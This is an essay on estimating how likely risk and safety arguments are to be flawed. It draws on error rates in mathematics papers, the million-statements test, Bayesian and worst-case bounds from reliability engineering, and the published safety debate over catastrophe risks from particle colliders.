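A proof in pure mathematics needs no measurements and no model of the physical world, so when one fails, the reasoning is at fault. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport looked for data on how often this happens, found almost none, and compiled some himself.

Lamport (2022), in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, used 84 reviews by George Bergman, a Berkeley algebraist who reviewed published papers for *Mathematical Reviews* and, unusually, read them carefully. Lamport judged that 28 of the reviews, a third, reported a serious error, meaning a false statement that the paper's author had believed and could not easily have corrected. In 11 of these cases (13% of the 84), a result itself was wrong. In the other 17, the error was only in the proof. This distinction matters a good deal when estimating the risk that remains if an argument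 is flawed.

The sample is small, and all of it comes from one reviewer in one field. Lamport also had to judge what each author had believed, to separate errors from misprints. He classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and found 17 errors both times, which he finds somewhat reassuring. The agreement is weak support, because he could not decide about one review and counted it as error-free to make the totals match. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), he also apologised for having said in several talks that a third of published papers contained incorrect theorems, when he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems.

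Errors also spread from paper to paper. Among the first 51 reviews, eight reported incorrect results, and two of those results were wrong because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found mistakes.

In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) used an automated system to check more than 65,000 mathematics papers. It reported errors in 3.6% to 13.6% of them, depending on the field. The papers with reported errors included seven by Euler and some by Fields Medal winners and by Rivin himself. These percentages may be too high, since automated checkers raise false alarms. In *To Err Is Human*, the experts rejected about one in six of the reported errors.

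*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated the statements of 50 theorems from the *Annals*, one of the most prestigious journals in mathematics, into a formal language that a computer can check. Seven of the theorems were false as printed because the paper had left out an assumption. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and an expert reader would probably have supplied them without noticing, so this is hardly evidence that 14% of the best mathematics is wrong. It does show that careful authors and referees can overlook a gap even in the sentence they care about most, the statement of the theorem.

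The checkers' work contained more mistakes than the papers did. After the team had reviewed its 50 translations by hand, two AI systems found mistakes in 11 of them.

### From published papers to safety arguments

None of these figures is the flaw probability of a safety argument. A report on whether an experiment could destroy the Earth gets far more attention than an ordinary paper in ring theory. Its authors know what is at stake, and hostile readers have good reason to search it for mistakes. An argument that has survived such scrutiny should have a lower flaw probability than a newly published paper.

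Safety arguments are also more prone to flaws because they often combine several theories, and few reviewers are expert in all of them. To estimate the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, for instance, physicists need quantum chromodynamics, relativity and Hawking's theory of black hole radiation, and assumptions about how to combine them. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, suspects that mathematicians' sense for which claims are true works only within their own field. In a comment quoted in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, he adds that there does not seem to be a comparable "nose for truth" in risk assessment, because it is messy and interdisciplinary.

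There are too few safety arguments of this kind to estimate how often they are flawed. Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that the physicists who met at Berkeley one summer made two major thermonuclear calculations and got one right and one wrong, but two cases are too few to support an error rate of 50%. Later reviewers also found a gap in the safety case for the Brookhaven collider after it had been running for years.

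The evidence supports a flaw probability of roughly one in a thousand to one in a hundred for a careful argument that has had ordinary review. Intense scrutiny could justify a lower figure, though the data come nowhere near supporting one in a billion. Anyone who claims a lower figure should be able to say which checks would have caught which mistakes.

### The million-statements test

Error rates describe groups of papers, but a reader can also test a particular degree of confidence by asking how often they would be wrong if they were equally confident about many other things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality whose essays were the starting point for LessWrong, proposes this test in *Infinite Certainty*. Someone who claims to be 99.9999% confident implies that they could make a million statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. Making that many statements would take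 about a year, at one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day.

The statements have to be independent, so a long list of facts about prime numbers would not do. Yudkowsky thinks that 99.99% confidence, or one error in 10,000, might be attainable for 2 + 2 = 4, but not for "53 is a prime number". It is easy to check that 53 is prime, since none of 2, 3, 5 and 7 divides it. His point is that a person who made 10,000 separate claims of that difficulty, each needing a fresh method, would slip more than once. He refers to an anecdote by Peter de Blanc about a man who was certain that 7 was prime and agreed to bet on a series of other numbers. The man lost $100 when he said that 51 was prime. (It is 3 × 17.)

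In September 2008, Yudkowsky applied the test to the Large Hadron Collider. He concluded that he could not make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. Taken at face value, this puts the probability of disaster above one in a million. But he also saw no good reason to single out this disaster for so much probability, which left him with two conflicting judgements.

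The test concerns the overall estimate, because a statement can be true even if the argument for it is flawed. A version for the flaw probability is easier to use, because readers can compare it with the published record. According to Ord and colleagues, a flaw probability of one in 10,000 means that only one in 10,000 independent arguments of similar apparent merit would contain a serious error. That would be a far lower error rate than Bergman found in ring theory.

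### Whether past errors are a reason for doubt

In the LessWrong post *Advancing Certainty*, komponisto argues that people who worry about overconfidence have gone too far. Komponisto thinks the million-statements test is misleading because picturing a year of pronouncements makes us think of tiredness and carelessness, which have nothing to do with the evidence for any one claim. Komponisto would rather we imagined programming our model of the world into a computer, having it calculate probabilities from the data in thousands of cases, and asking how many of those verdicts would be wrong.

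The more important argument is that an estimate of the probability that a model is wrong needs support, like any other belief. People tend to justify their distrust of a very small probability by citing their own youthful errors or Lord Kelvin, whose calculations seemed to rule out evolution by natural selection. Komponisto replies that we now know what Kelvin got wrong and can avoid it. Once scientists have understood and corrected a mistake, it is weaker evidence that their successors are wrong. Pointing out that science has been wrong before is therefore not enough to answer a precise calculation.

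Komponisto is right that a flaw probability needs reasons, and sounding modest (one in a hundred) or scientific (one in a billion) is not a reason. But most of the error rates above come from people who could have learned from Kelvin's mistake. Correcting a known mistake does not remove the unknown ones, which can last a long time even in widely used work. Ord and colleagues mention a standard search routine in the Java programming language that contained a bug for nine years, because it failed only on very large lists.

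The imagined computer does not solve the problem either, because the probabilities it prints are internal estimates, which assume that the model is right and that the programmer entered it correctly. When asked how often a working pocket calculator gets a basic sum wrong, one commenter on the post guessed less than once in 10,000 and thought that by far the most likely cause was the user pressing the wrong keys.

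Several other commenters answered that reasons had already been given. One said that human brains are error-prone hardware, which is a reason for doubt even when nobody can point to a particular mistake. Another said that in experiments on hard questions, people who claimed 99% confidence were wrong about 40% of the time. Komponisto accepted that such experiments should shift a physicist's probabilities somewhat, but asked by how much. According to physics, the probability that a marble statue will wave its arm is fantastically small, and Komponisto questioned whether a physicist should raise it to one in a hundred because of a survey about overconfidence.

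That would be absurd, but another commenter gave a sensible correction. If you saw the statue wave, you would suspect an elaborate prank, in which someone had sawn the arm off a duplicate and switched the statues while you were distracted. The commenter put the probability of such a prank at about one in a million. This is far higher than the figure from physics, and it is based on a specific way the calculation could fail to apply.

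The lottery is a difficult case for the test. A commenter asked whether anyone could make a million statements like "I will not win the lottery" without being wrong. If not, the test seems to imply that the chance of winning is at least one in a million, so everybody should play when the jackpot is large enough. Some replied that at odds of one in 100 million, a person could easily make a million such statements without error. But those statements all rest on the same reasoning, and the test requires a million different kinds of statement. The original commenter concluded that the test was flawed. There may not be a million different subjects on which anyone can be this confident, but there are certainly a million cases in which we can calculate the odds well.

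That seems right for lotteries like Bob's, which need no correction. It helps much less with a new physics experiment, because we don't know whether the odds can be calculated well.

High confidence is still possible where the checks are good enough. In a discussion of *The dangers of zero and one*, a commenter claimed that one could be 99.99% sure, and probably 99.9999% sure, that 1,159 is prime by writing a program to try every possible divisor, looking the number up in a table, and applying a separate mathematical test by hand. The commenter put the chance of failure well below one in a thousand for the program and well below one in a hundred for the table, and considered the methods almost independent. If so, the program and the table would both fail less than once in 100,000 times, even before the third test. The commenter admitted not having checked the number, which is 19 × 61, as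 any of the three methods would have shown.

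## How likely the catastrophe is if the argument is flawed

Retractions, errata and mistaken proofs give some evidence of how likely an argument is to be flawed. Nobody has a similar record for how likely the catastrophe is if the argument is flawed, because that would take a collection of flawed safety arguments and a count of the catastrophes that followed them. Ord and colleagues call this second probability the most difficult number in the formula to estimate, and they think few people would dispute that we have very little idea what it should be.

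The value chosen for the risk if the argument is flawed makes a large difference. Only this value changes in the table below, while the team's internal estimate stays at one in a billion and the probability of a flaw stays at one in a thousand.

| Risk if flawed | Overall estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 (the catastrophe is certain) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
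| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Two readers who agree about everything in the team's report, and about how likely it is to contain a mistake, can still reach overall estimates that differ by a factor of a million.

### Falling back on the prior

The simplest approach is to treat a flawed argument as no evidence either way, so that the risk if the argument is flawed equals the prior. In Alexander's two examples, the prior is 50% for the election and one in a billion for Bob's lottery ticket.

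Both questions have two possible answers, since the incumbent wins or loses and so does Bob, so the number of answers can't determine the prior. The reader starts at 50% on the election because he imagines two serious candidates and knows nothing that favors either. Bob holds one ticket among a billion, so his chance of winning starts far lower. Someone who starts at 50% because a collider will either destroy the Earth or not is assuming that the two outcomes are equally likely merely because there are two of them.

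A tiny prior gives a tiny floor under the overall estimate. With a flaw probability of one in a thousand, a prior of one in a hundred gives a floor of one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the team's figure. A prior of one in a billion gives a floor of one in a trillion, which is negligible. So the correction matters only for hazards that were reasonably plausible before anyone argued against them.

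In *It is hard not to write satire*, Sandberg (2008) asked how plausible a hazard is if it has never occurred, and at what point a fear becomes so far-fetched that physicists need not write papers to rebut it. He took up these questions after finding a physics paper that he at first mistook for a joke. The paper responded to claims made in court by arguing that the liquid helium that cools the Large Hadron Collider would not explode.

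He answers by judging each fear by its prior probability, which should be higher if the scenario is coherent and if accepted theories permit it. The possibility that the collider might create killer tomatoes gets an extremely low prior. A dangerous black hole gets a much higher one, though still very low, because black holes fit some physical theories that nobody has ruled out.

This ranks the fears but doesn't give them probabilities, and Sandberg finds one that is hard even to rank. Many people believe that a god intervenes in the world, and some of them might think particle physics impious. Sandberg doesn't believe this, but he finds it hard to claim that vengeful gods are so much less probable than extra dimensions of space that only the extra dimensions deserve a risk assessment. He admits that he is setting his own judgement against that of a couple of billion believers, but he argues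 that their beliefs are correlated, so their number is much weaker evidence than if each had reached the belief separately.

The prior is also only a default value for the risk if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still be evidence of safety. If an astronomer makes a small slip in calculating that an asteroid will miss the Earth by ten million kilometres, the asteroid will probably still miss, and the reader's estimate should stay well below the prior. The reason an argument fails can also push the estimate above the prior. If a safety argument for an experiment fails because particles interact more strongly than physicists believed, the experiment may be more dangerous than the reader first assumed.

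### When the theory behind the fear also predicts safety

One commenter on Alexander's essay argued that flaws in the physics should make us less afraid of the Large Hadron Collider. The standard model of particle physics, combined with general relativity, does not predict that the collider can make microscopic black holes. String theory, a proposed deeper theory of matter and gravity, allows for them, but it also implies that black holes evaporate, and that small ones do so much faster than large ones. If string theory is wrong, the commenter said, we return to a prior on which microscopic black holes probably don't exist, and a disaster becomes less likely.

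The last step goes slightly too far. If string theory is right, any black holes evaporate and the risk is already close to zero, so a failure of the theory cannot reduce it much. The failure instead lowers the probability of black holes of any kind, including harmless ones. Still, the comment gives a good reason to think the risk is small if the argument is flawed. A reader who gives up the theory also gives up most of the reason to worry about black holes. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the collider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of swallowing the Earth because physicists are wrong about such things once in a thousand times.

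The comment's main argument covers cases where the whole theory fails. A disaster requires only part of it to fail, so that black holes form as predicted but don't evaporate. The commenter also considered this case and thought it very unlikely, because three things would have to be true together. Some other theory would have to predict microscopic black holes that evaporate far more slowly. That theory would have to be simpler than the current one, and hence more probable. And physicists would have to have missed it for decades, although they have explored the simple theories thoroughly.

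Another commenter replied that a theory's complexity affects only our prior for it, not whether it is true. That is correct, but the risk if the argument is flawed is meant to express a reader's credence, so a low prior is enough to support the first commenter's point. The weak point in the first commenter's argument is the requirement that the alternative be more probable than the current theory. If the internal estimate is one in a billion, an alternative theory with a probability of one in 100,000 is probable enough to matter.

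Some numbers, all of them invented, show how much the objection achieves. Split the ways in which the argument could be flawed into two kinds:

P(X | ¬A) = P(X | whole theory fails) × P(whole theory fails | ¬A) + P(X | only evaporation fails) × P(only evaporation fails | ¬A)

Suppose that a flaw has a 99% chance of being a failure of the whole theory, in which case there are no black holes and no risk. In the other 1% of cases only the prediction of evaporation fails, and the chance of disaster is then one in a hundred. The risk if flawed is

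(0 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01) = 10⁻⁴

Without the objection, the reader might have put the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed at one in a hundred. The objection lowers that to one in ten thousand. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the residual risk is one in ten million, which is still a hundred times as high as an estimate of one in a billion from the argument itself.

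The objection doesn't arise for other hazards. Astronomers can see an asteroid through a telescope, and it will still be there if they have miscalculated its orbit. If a theory fails, it may remove the reason for fear along with the reassurance when both come from that theory, but it removes only the reassurance when the fear comes from observation.

### Whether naming a disaster gives it too much credit

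Another commenter on Alexander's essay worried that casual readers take warnings against very low probabilities as permission to "privilege the hypothesis". This means singling out one possibility from a great many without evidence, then taking it seriously because people are discussing it. The commenter's example was someone who raises the probability that God exists from very small to moderately small. The commenter felt sure this was wrong but had no excellent argument against it.

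A one-in-a-thousand chance that the safety argument is flawed covers every way it could be mistaken, and in most of these nothing terrible happens. For example, the physicists may have the wrong formula for how often two particles scatter, and the detectors then record slightly more debris than expected. The risk if flawed is the share of that one in a thousand in which the named disaster happens. Anyone who concludes that the disaster itself has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening has assumed that every flaw in the argument would lead to it.

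None of this justifies setting the share at zero. Its size depends on the reasons for fearing the disaster before anyone argued against it. Physicists had discussed making black holes in colliders for scientific reasons, without regarding them as a hazard, before critics questioned whether the black holes would evaporate. A disaster that someone invents in the middle of an argument has no such support, and inventing it should not change its probability.

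According to Sandberg, social standing strongly affects whose fears get investigated. If the Catholic Church worried about divine intervention at the collider, there would be a report about it, while an unknown person who posts a paper describing a disaster may get less attention than the paper deserves. He thinks this is often rational because people with good judgement tend to become prominent, but he considers that tendency weak. So whether an official report exists is only modest evidence of whether the hazard was ever plausible.

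### Harmless and critical flaws

A flaw is harmless here if the conclusion still holds after the flaw is corrected, and critical if the correction leaves the conclusion without support. According to Ord and colleagues, the two researchers who repaired the gap in the Brookhaven collider's safety case still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The gap was therefore harmless, at least if the repair was sound.

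"Flawed" can mean containing any mistake or only a critical one. The broader definition makes a flaw more probable, because it counts more arguments as flawed. It also lowers the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, because the extra arguments have true conclusions despite their mistakes. The residual risk is the product of these two probabilities, and it is the same under either definition as long as the reader uses one definition for both.

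Lamport's count of errors in mathematics papers gives the same chance of a wrong result under two definitions of "flawed". Of the 84 papers, 28 contained a serious error, and in 11 of those the result itself was wrong. If "flawed" means containing any serious error, the chance of a flaw is 28/84, or 33%, and the chance of a wrong result given a flaw is 11/28, or 39%. The product is 13%. If "flawed" means that the result is wrong, the chance of a flaw is 11/84, or 13%, and the chance of a wrong result given a flaw is 100%, so the product is again 13%.

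Multiplying the flaw probability from the broad definition by the probability conditional on a flaw from the narrow one gives 33% × 100%, or 33%, which is about two and a half times too high. Lamport apologised for this mistake. The opposite mixture gives 13% × 39%, or 5%, which is about two and a half times too low.

The errors can be much larger for catastrophes. As an invented example, suppose that 20 out of 1,000 safety arguments contain a mistake, and that two of those mistakes are critical. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is one in a hundred when the mistake is critical and negligible when it is harmless.

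| Flaw probability | Risk if flawed | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Any mistake: 2% | Any mistake: 0.1% | 1 in 50,000 (correct) |
| Critical flaws only: 0.2% | Critical flaws only: 1% | 1 in 50,000 (correct) |
| Any mistake: 2% | Critical flaws only: 1% | 1 in 5,000 (ten times too high) |
| Critical flaws only: 0.2% | Any mistake: 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 (ten times too low) |

The mistake in the third row is easy to make. Published error rates often include minor flaws, since checkers report whatever they find, but people imagining a flawed safety argument tend to picture a flaw that destroys it. A critic of an experiment who combines the two will exaggerate the danger, perhaps in good faith. A defender can understate the danger by pointing out that serious flaws are rare and then adding that most flaws make no difference.

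Most flaws in mathematical proofs seem to be harmless. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* reports, from cases and anecdotes, that the claim of a flawed proof seems to be true much more often than false. *Proofs of false statements* discusses a narrower category, in which mathematicians accepted a flawed proof of a false statement for a significant time. Such cases are hard to think of in the main areas of mathematics.

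Flaws are probably harmless less often in safety arguments than in mathematical proofs. Mathematicians can often fill a gap in a proof because they already had a good sense that the theorem was true, and Sandberg doubts that risk assessors have anything comparable.

### The Bayesian version

Bayes' theorem offers a way to correct the estimate without deciding what counts as a flaw. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of one in five, for example, is odds of one to four. The theorem then says

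posterior odds = prior odds × P(argument survives review | danger) / P(argument survives review | no danger)

Here "danger" means that the catastrophe would happen if the experiment went ahead. The prior odds are the reader's odds of danger before he hears the argument. The posterior odds are his odds after learning that a team has made a safety argument and that reviewers have found nothing wrong with it. The fraction measures how much this news should change his odds.

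Suppose the reader starts with a prior of one in 10,000. If the danger is real, a safety argument has to contain a mistake, and he thinks there is a 2% chance that a team would produce such an argument and get it past the reviewers. If there is no danger, he thinks there is a 90% chance that an argument would survive. (The other 10% allows for teams that fail to find a good argument and reviewers who reject one.) The posterior odds are

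10⁻⁴ × 0.02 / 0.9 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶

For numbers this small, odds and probabilities are practically equal, so the reader's overall estimate is about one in 450,000. The argument has lowered it by a factor of 45. It doesn't matter whether the team's internal estimate was one in a billion or one in a trillion, as long as that figure doesn't affect how easily a mistaken argument gets through.

All three inputs are illustrative. The answer depends most on how often reviewers pass a safety argument for something dangerous, and nobody has measured that rate. If it were 0.2%, the answer would be ten times smaller. The 90% matters much less, since any value between 50% and 100% would change the answer by less than a factor of two.

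The 2% also depends on who makes the argument. A team that would publish a reassuring report whatever it found, and chose friendly reviewers, might get a mistaken argument through half the time. The overall estimate would then be about one in 18,000, about half the prior. If an argument would have survived equally often with or without the danger, its survival is not evidence about whether the danger is real.

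The Bayesian version gives the same residual risk as the formula. Suppose the argument concludes that the catastrophe is impossible, so it must be flawed if the danger is real. Suppose also that when there is no danger, the argument is sound and survives in 88% of cases, and is flawed but survives in 2%, which together make up the 90%. About 2.2% of surviving arguments are then flawed. If a surviving argument is flawed, the risk is still the prior of one in 10,000, because a flawed argument is equally likely to survive whether or not there is danger. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 2 × 10⁻⁶ again.

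Now suppose that the reader stops counting harmless mistakes as flaws, and that this reduces the 2% to 0.2% in the cases without danger. The flaw probability falls to about 0.22% and the risk if flawed rises to about one in a thousand, so their product doesn't change. The example also shows that falling back on the prior is correct if flawed arguments are as likely to survive when there is no danger as when there is. If they are more likely to survive when the danger is real, the risk if flawed is higher than the prior.

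The risk that remains after reviewers pass a safety argument depends on the prior, which is how likely the catastrophe was to begin with. Suppose reviewers would pass 2% of mistaken safety arguments. Concluding that an argument they have passed leaves a 2% risk ignores the prior, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. The 2% answer would be about right for a prior of 50%, but about 10,000 times too high for a prior of one in 10,000.

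Calibrationism holds that how confident a person should be depends on how reliable they can expect to be. In *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, Isaacs (2021) grants that this approach to rational belief is intuitively plausible but argues that it depends on the base-rate fallacy. If he is right, a reader needs a prior to get from a record of errors to an overall estimate, however good the record is.

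This leaves the prior as the main thing to argue about. If two readers agree about the reviewers but start with priors of one in a hundred and one in a million, their final estimates will still differ by a factor of about 10,000.

### Assuming the worst

Engineers sometimes have to approve a system without a defensible estimate of how badly it would perform if the claims about it were false. One solution is to assume the worst about anything the experts haven't stated.

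Bloomfield and colleagues start from the difficulty of getting a complete set of probabilities out of an expert. It may be a mistake even to suppose that the expert has one. He may be willing to say only that he has a doubt x about a claimed failure probability y. Many different patterns of belief fit such a statement, and the most pessimistic of them gives the ceiling from the discussion of Sizewell B:

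x + y − xy

Suppose a regulator needs a guarantee that the system has at most a one in a thousand chance of failing the next time it has to work. Bloomfield and colleagues work out three ways the expert can provide it.

| Claimed failure probability | Greatest doubt allowed | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 0.0009 | about 99.91% |
| 0 (the system never fails) | 0.001 | 99.9% |

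An expert who claims that the risk is exactly at the regulator's limit must be certain of the claim. Claiming a risk ten times lower helps him a lot, because he then needs only 99.91% confidence. He gains almost nothing by going further, since even a claim that the system is perfect requires 99.9% confidence.

Stricter requirements make the method nearly useless. To guarantee at most one failure in 100,000 demands, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence in an even stronger claim. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that experts would express so much confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

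In an experiment by the same researchers, 12 experts from several European countries assessed a safety system from a nuclear research project. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail on fewer than one demand in a hundred, and their beliefs as a whole implied a failure probability of about one in a hundred. With x = 0.1 and y = 0.01, the worst-case formula gives a bound of about 11%, which is about 11 times the probability their beliefs implied.

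An expert can improve on this if he knows something about how wrong the claim could be. Bloomfield and colleagues mention one who is sure that he is not out by more than a factor of 100. Suppose that he claims one failure in 10,000 demands, so that the worst possibility is one in a hundred. To guarantee one in a thousand, he then needs

(1 − x) × 10⁻⁴ + x × 10⁻² ≤ 10⁻³

This holds when x is at most about 0.09, so he needs only 91% confidence instead of the 99.91% required in the earlier calculation. But he now has to justify the factor of 100, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such assumptions are harder to defend.

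Bishop and colleagues adopted a milder bound of this kind in their 2024 paper on aircraft and other critical systems. Their assessor makes a claim, states a confidence in it, and gives a worst failure probability that he would accept as possible if the claim were false. In their example, he claims a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight with 99% confidence, and he is sure that the true figure is no worse than 10⁻³. The bound is

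(0.99 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.01 × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is 10,000 times the claimed figure, but a thousand times lower than the bound he would get by assuming a system with a false claim always fails. Bishop and colleagues think the milder assumption is often reasonable, because false safety claims usually do not seem to be very dangerously wrong. They accept that some assessors will not trust any upper limit below 1. They also explain that a record of safe flights would gradually lower the bound, and they recommend that companies and regulators study how often claims have been wrong and by how much. The 99% and the 10⁻³ in the example are illustrations and do not come from such a study.

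An assessor can lower the bound before the first flight by having something to fall back on. Suppose that if the claim of 10⁻⁹ is false, he is still 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵, and that his worst case remains 10⁻³. The bound becomes

(0.99 × 10⁻⁹) + 0.01 × (0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The fallback reduces it about ninefold. Bishop and colleagues recommend building safety arguments from a sequence of claims like this, each of which can still be relied on if the stronger one before it is false.

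The most pessimistic assumption for one question may be optimistic for another. An assessor might have a 1% doubt about a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ and assume that the system always fails if the claim is false. That is the most pessimistic assumption about the first flight. But if the plane lands safely, a system that always fails is ruled out, and he must conclude that the claim is certainly true, which one safe landing cannot justify. He should also have considered systems that fail once in a hundred or once in a thousand flights, which could easily have survived the first one.

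*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, notes that no single prior is the worst for every question, and that using the worst-case prior from a different question leads to unjustified optimism. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) look for the worst answer to a particular question across a collection of possible inference problems. Their question is how likely a piece of software is to run without failure in future.

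These bounds are harder to apply to a global catastrophe than to aircraft. An aviation regulator can check how often the worst certified designs crashed, but nobody can collect similar data on experiments that destroyed the world. Setting the probability of catastrophe at 1 if the argument is flawed avoids underestimating it, but this treats every unsound argument for safety as proof of danger, even when the feared catastrophe was far-fetched. A lower figure has to be justified by something about the hazard itself. For example, a black hole must both form and fail to evaporate before it can do harm.

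## The safety arguments for particle colliders

Physicists have debated in print since 1983 whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. They have proposed several safety arguments, found mistakes in some and given up others. Their papers are probably the best record we have of how well such arguments withstand scrutiny.

A collider accelerates two beams of particles almost to the speed of light and makes them collide head-on. Two machines have caused most of the worry. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York, was about to start colliding gold nuclei in 1999. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, started up in 2008 and mostly collides protons.

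### Vacuum decay, strangelets and black holes

Physicists think of empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, much as water can be liquid or ice. The state we live in may not have the lowest energy. If a violent enough collision pushed a small region into a lower-energy state, that region could expand at close to the speed of light, and no known form of matter would survive inside it. Physicists call this vacuum decay.

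Another fear concerns strange matter, which would contain strange quarks as well as the lighter up and down quarks that make up ordinary nuclei. Theorists have suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A small lump of it, called a strangelet, would be harmless if positively charged, because it would collect electrons and sit inside a solid like any other nucleus. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb nuclei, and might keep growing until it had consumed the planet. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculate that this would leave a ball about 100 metres in radius with the mass of the Earth.

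The alarm may have begun with a comment in *Scientific American* in July 1999, in which the physicist Frank Wilczek compared strangelets, small lumps of strange matter, to ice-9, a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. Brookhaven's director then commissioned a safety review, which Wilczek wrote with Jaffe, Busza and one other colleague. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* gives four conditions that must all hold for strangelets to be dangerous: strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it must last long enough to do harm, its most stable form must have a negative charge, and a collision must be able to produce it. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely and knew of no plausible reason why the last two would hold.

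The third fear is that a collision could pack enough energy into a small enough space to form a microscopic black hole. If the black hole lasted, it might sink into the Earth and consume the planet.

### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are particles that cross space at close to the speed of light. They constantly hit the Earth's atmosphere, the Moon and the stars, and some carry far more energy than any collider can supply. The cosmic-ray argument is that if collisions at these energies could cause a disaster, cosmic rays would already have caused it.

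A cosmic ray usually hits something at rest, so most of its energy goes into forward motion. To match a 14 TeV collision at the LHC (a TeV is a trillion electronvolts), a cosmic ray hitting a proton at rest needs about 100,000 TeV. Physicists have recorded cosmic rays with a thousand times that energy.

Hut and Rees (1983), in *How stable is our vacuum?*, used the argument against vacuum decay. They considered our past light cone, the region of space and time from which something travelling at the speed of light could have reached us by now. Any bubble that started there would already have arrived. They calculated that this region had survived some 100,000 collisions between cosmic rays at energies of 100 million TeV or more, about seven million times the energy of an LHC collision.

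Hut and Rees had considered collisions between elementary particles, and RHIC would use whole nuclei. Hut, in *Vacuum Stability*, recounts how he extended the argument to heavy nuclei in 1984 and again found no reason to worry. In their review for Brookhaven, Jaffe and colleagues updated the numbers. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energies had taken place in our past light cone. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in its planned ten years. If none of the natural collisions started a decay, the chance that one of RHIC's would is at most about

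(2 × 10¹¹) / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

Gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so the bound for gold is weaker, at 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

Vacuum decay now seems more plausible than it once did, but harder to trigger. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) reports that the standard model of particle physics now seems to imply that our vacuum is not the lowest-energy state. But starting a decay would take about 1,000 Higgs bosons in the same place, and Strumia finds that a high-energy collision is about as unlikely to produce this as the vacuum is to decay by itself. He also thinks that cosmic rays collide far more often near their sources than in open space, so earlier counts of natural collisions were probably too low by tens of orders of magnitude.

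However, this version of the cosmic-ray argument treats our own survival as evidence of safety, which is a flaw that nobody corrected until 2005.

### From cosmic rays to supernovae

The cosmic-ray argument is harder to apply to strangelets, because their speed affects whether they survive. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays reach its surface, and billions of years of them have not turned it into strange matter. Dar and colleagues calculate that the Moon's survival shows only that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth in five years is at most about one in a thousand. The survival of the stars gives a far stronger limit. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would probably be moving at nearly the speed of light, and would break up when it hit other nuclei. RHIC could make strangelets that were almost at rest, which would have a fair chance of surviving.

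Dar and colleagues therefore looked for a natural process that resembles a collider, and found it in the rare cases where two cosmic rays of similar energy meet head-on in space. Let p be the chance that one gold collision at RHIC makes a slow strangelet. From measurements of heavy nuclei in cosmic rays, they estimate that such collisions over ten billion years would have left about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of space. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of thin gas, so the chance that it contains a strangelet is

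10⁵⁷ × 10⁻⁴¹ × p = 10¹⁶ × p

A galaxy with 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars would then lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p of them each year. A star that turned into strange matter would explode much like a supernova, and astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Dar and colleagues argue that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had added half as many again. That limits strangelet explosions to 2.5 per thousand years, so p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet is below

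2 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁹ = 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year

This is the 30-step paper for which Ord and colleagues put the chance of a mistake at about 0.3%.

The most serious problem that other physicists found was the model's assumption about how long strangelets last. Jaffe and colleagues report that the bound does not hold if a strangelet is unstable but survives for longer than about a ten-millionth of a second. Strangelets made in space would then decay long before they became part of a star, so the supernova rate would not be evidence about them. A strangelet made at RHIC would still reach the surrounding matter in time to do harm.

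Dar and colleagues admitted that an opponent could always invent a special hypothesis to get around their bound. They gave the example of strange matter that is stable only in lumps smaller than the Earth, so that a strangelet could consume a planet but would leave a star looking normal. They put the chance of this at about 10⁻⁴⁹, because the constants of the theory would have to take almost exactly the right values. That figure assumes the constants were equally likely to take any value in a wide range, and nobody can be nearly sure enough of that assumption to justify a probability so small.

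Jaffe and colleagues point out that losing the bound does not make strangelets more likely. They relied mainly on the theoretical case against the four conditions and used the evidence from the Moon and stars as additional support. They thought RHIC was even less likely to make strangelets than earlier, lower-energy accelerators.

### Kent's criticisms

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected to how both groups had interpreted their results. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he observes that physicists normally ignore a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right, and pay even less attention to a scenario that requires two or three such hypotheses to be true. That is sensible in everyday research, but he considers even a one-in-a-million chance of error alarmingly high when the question is whether the world will end.

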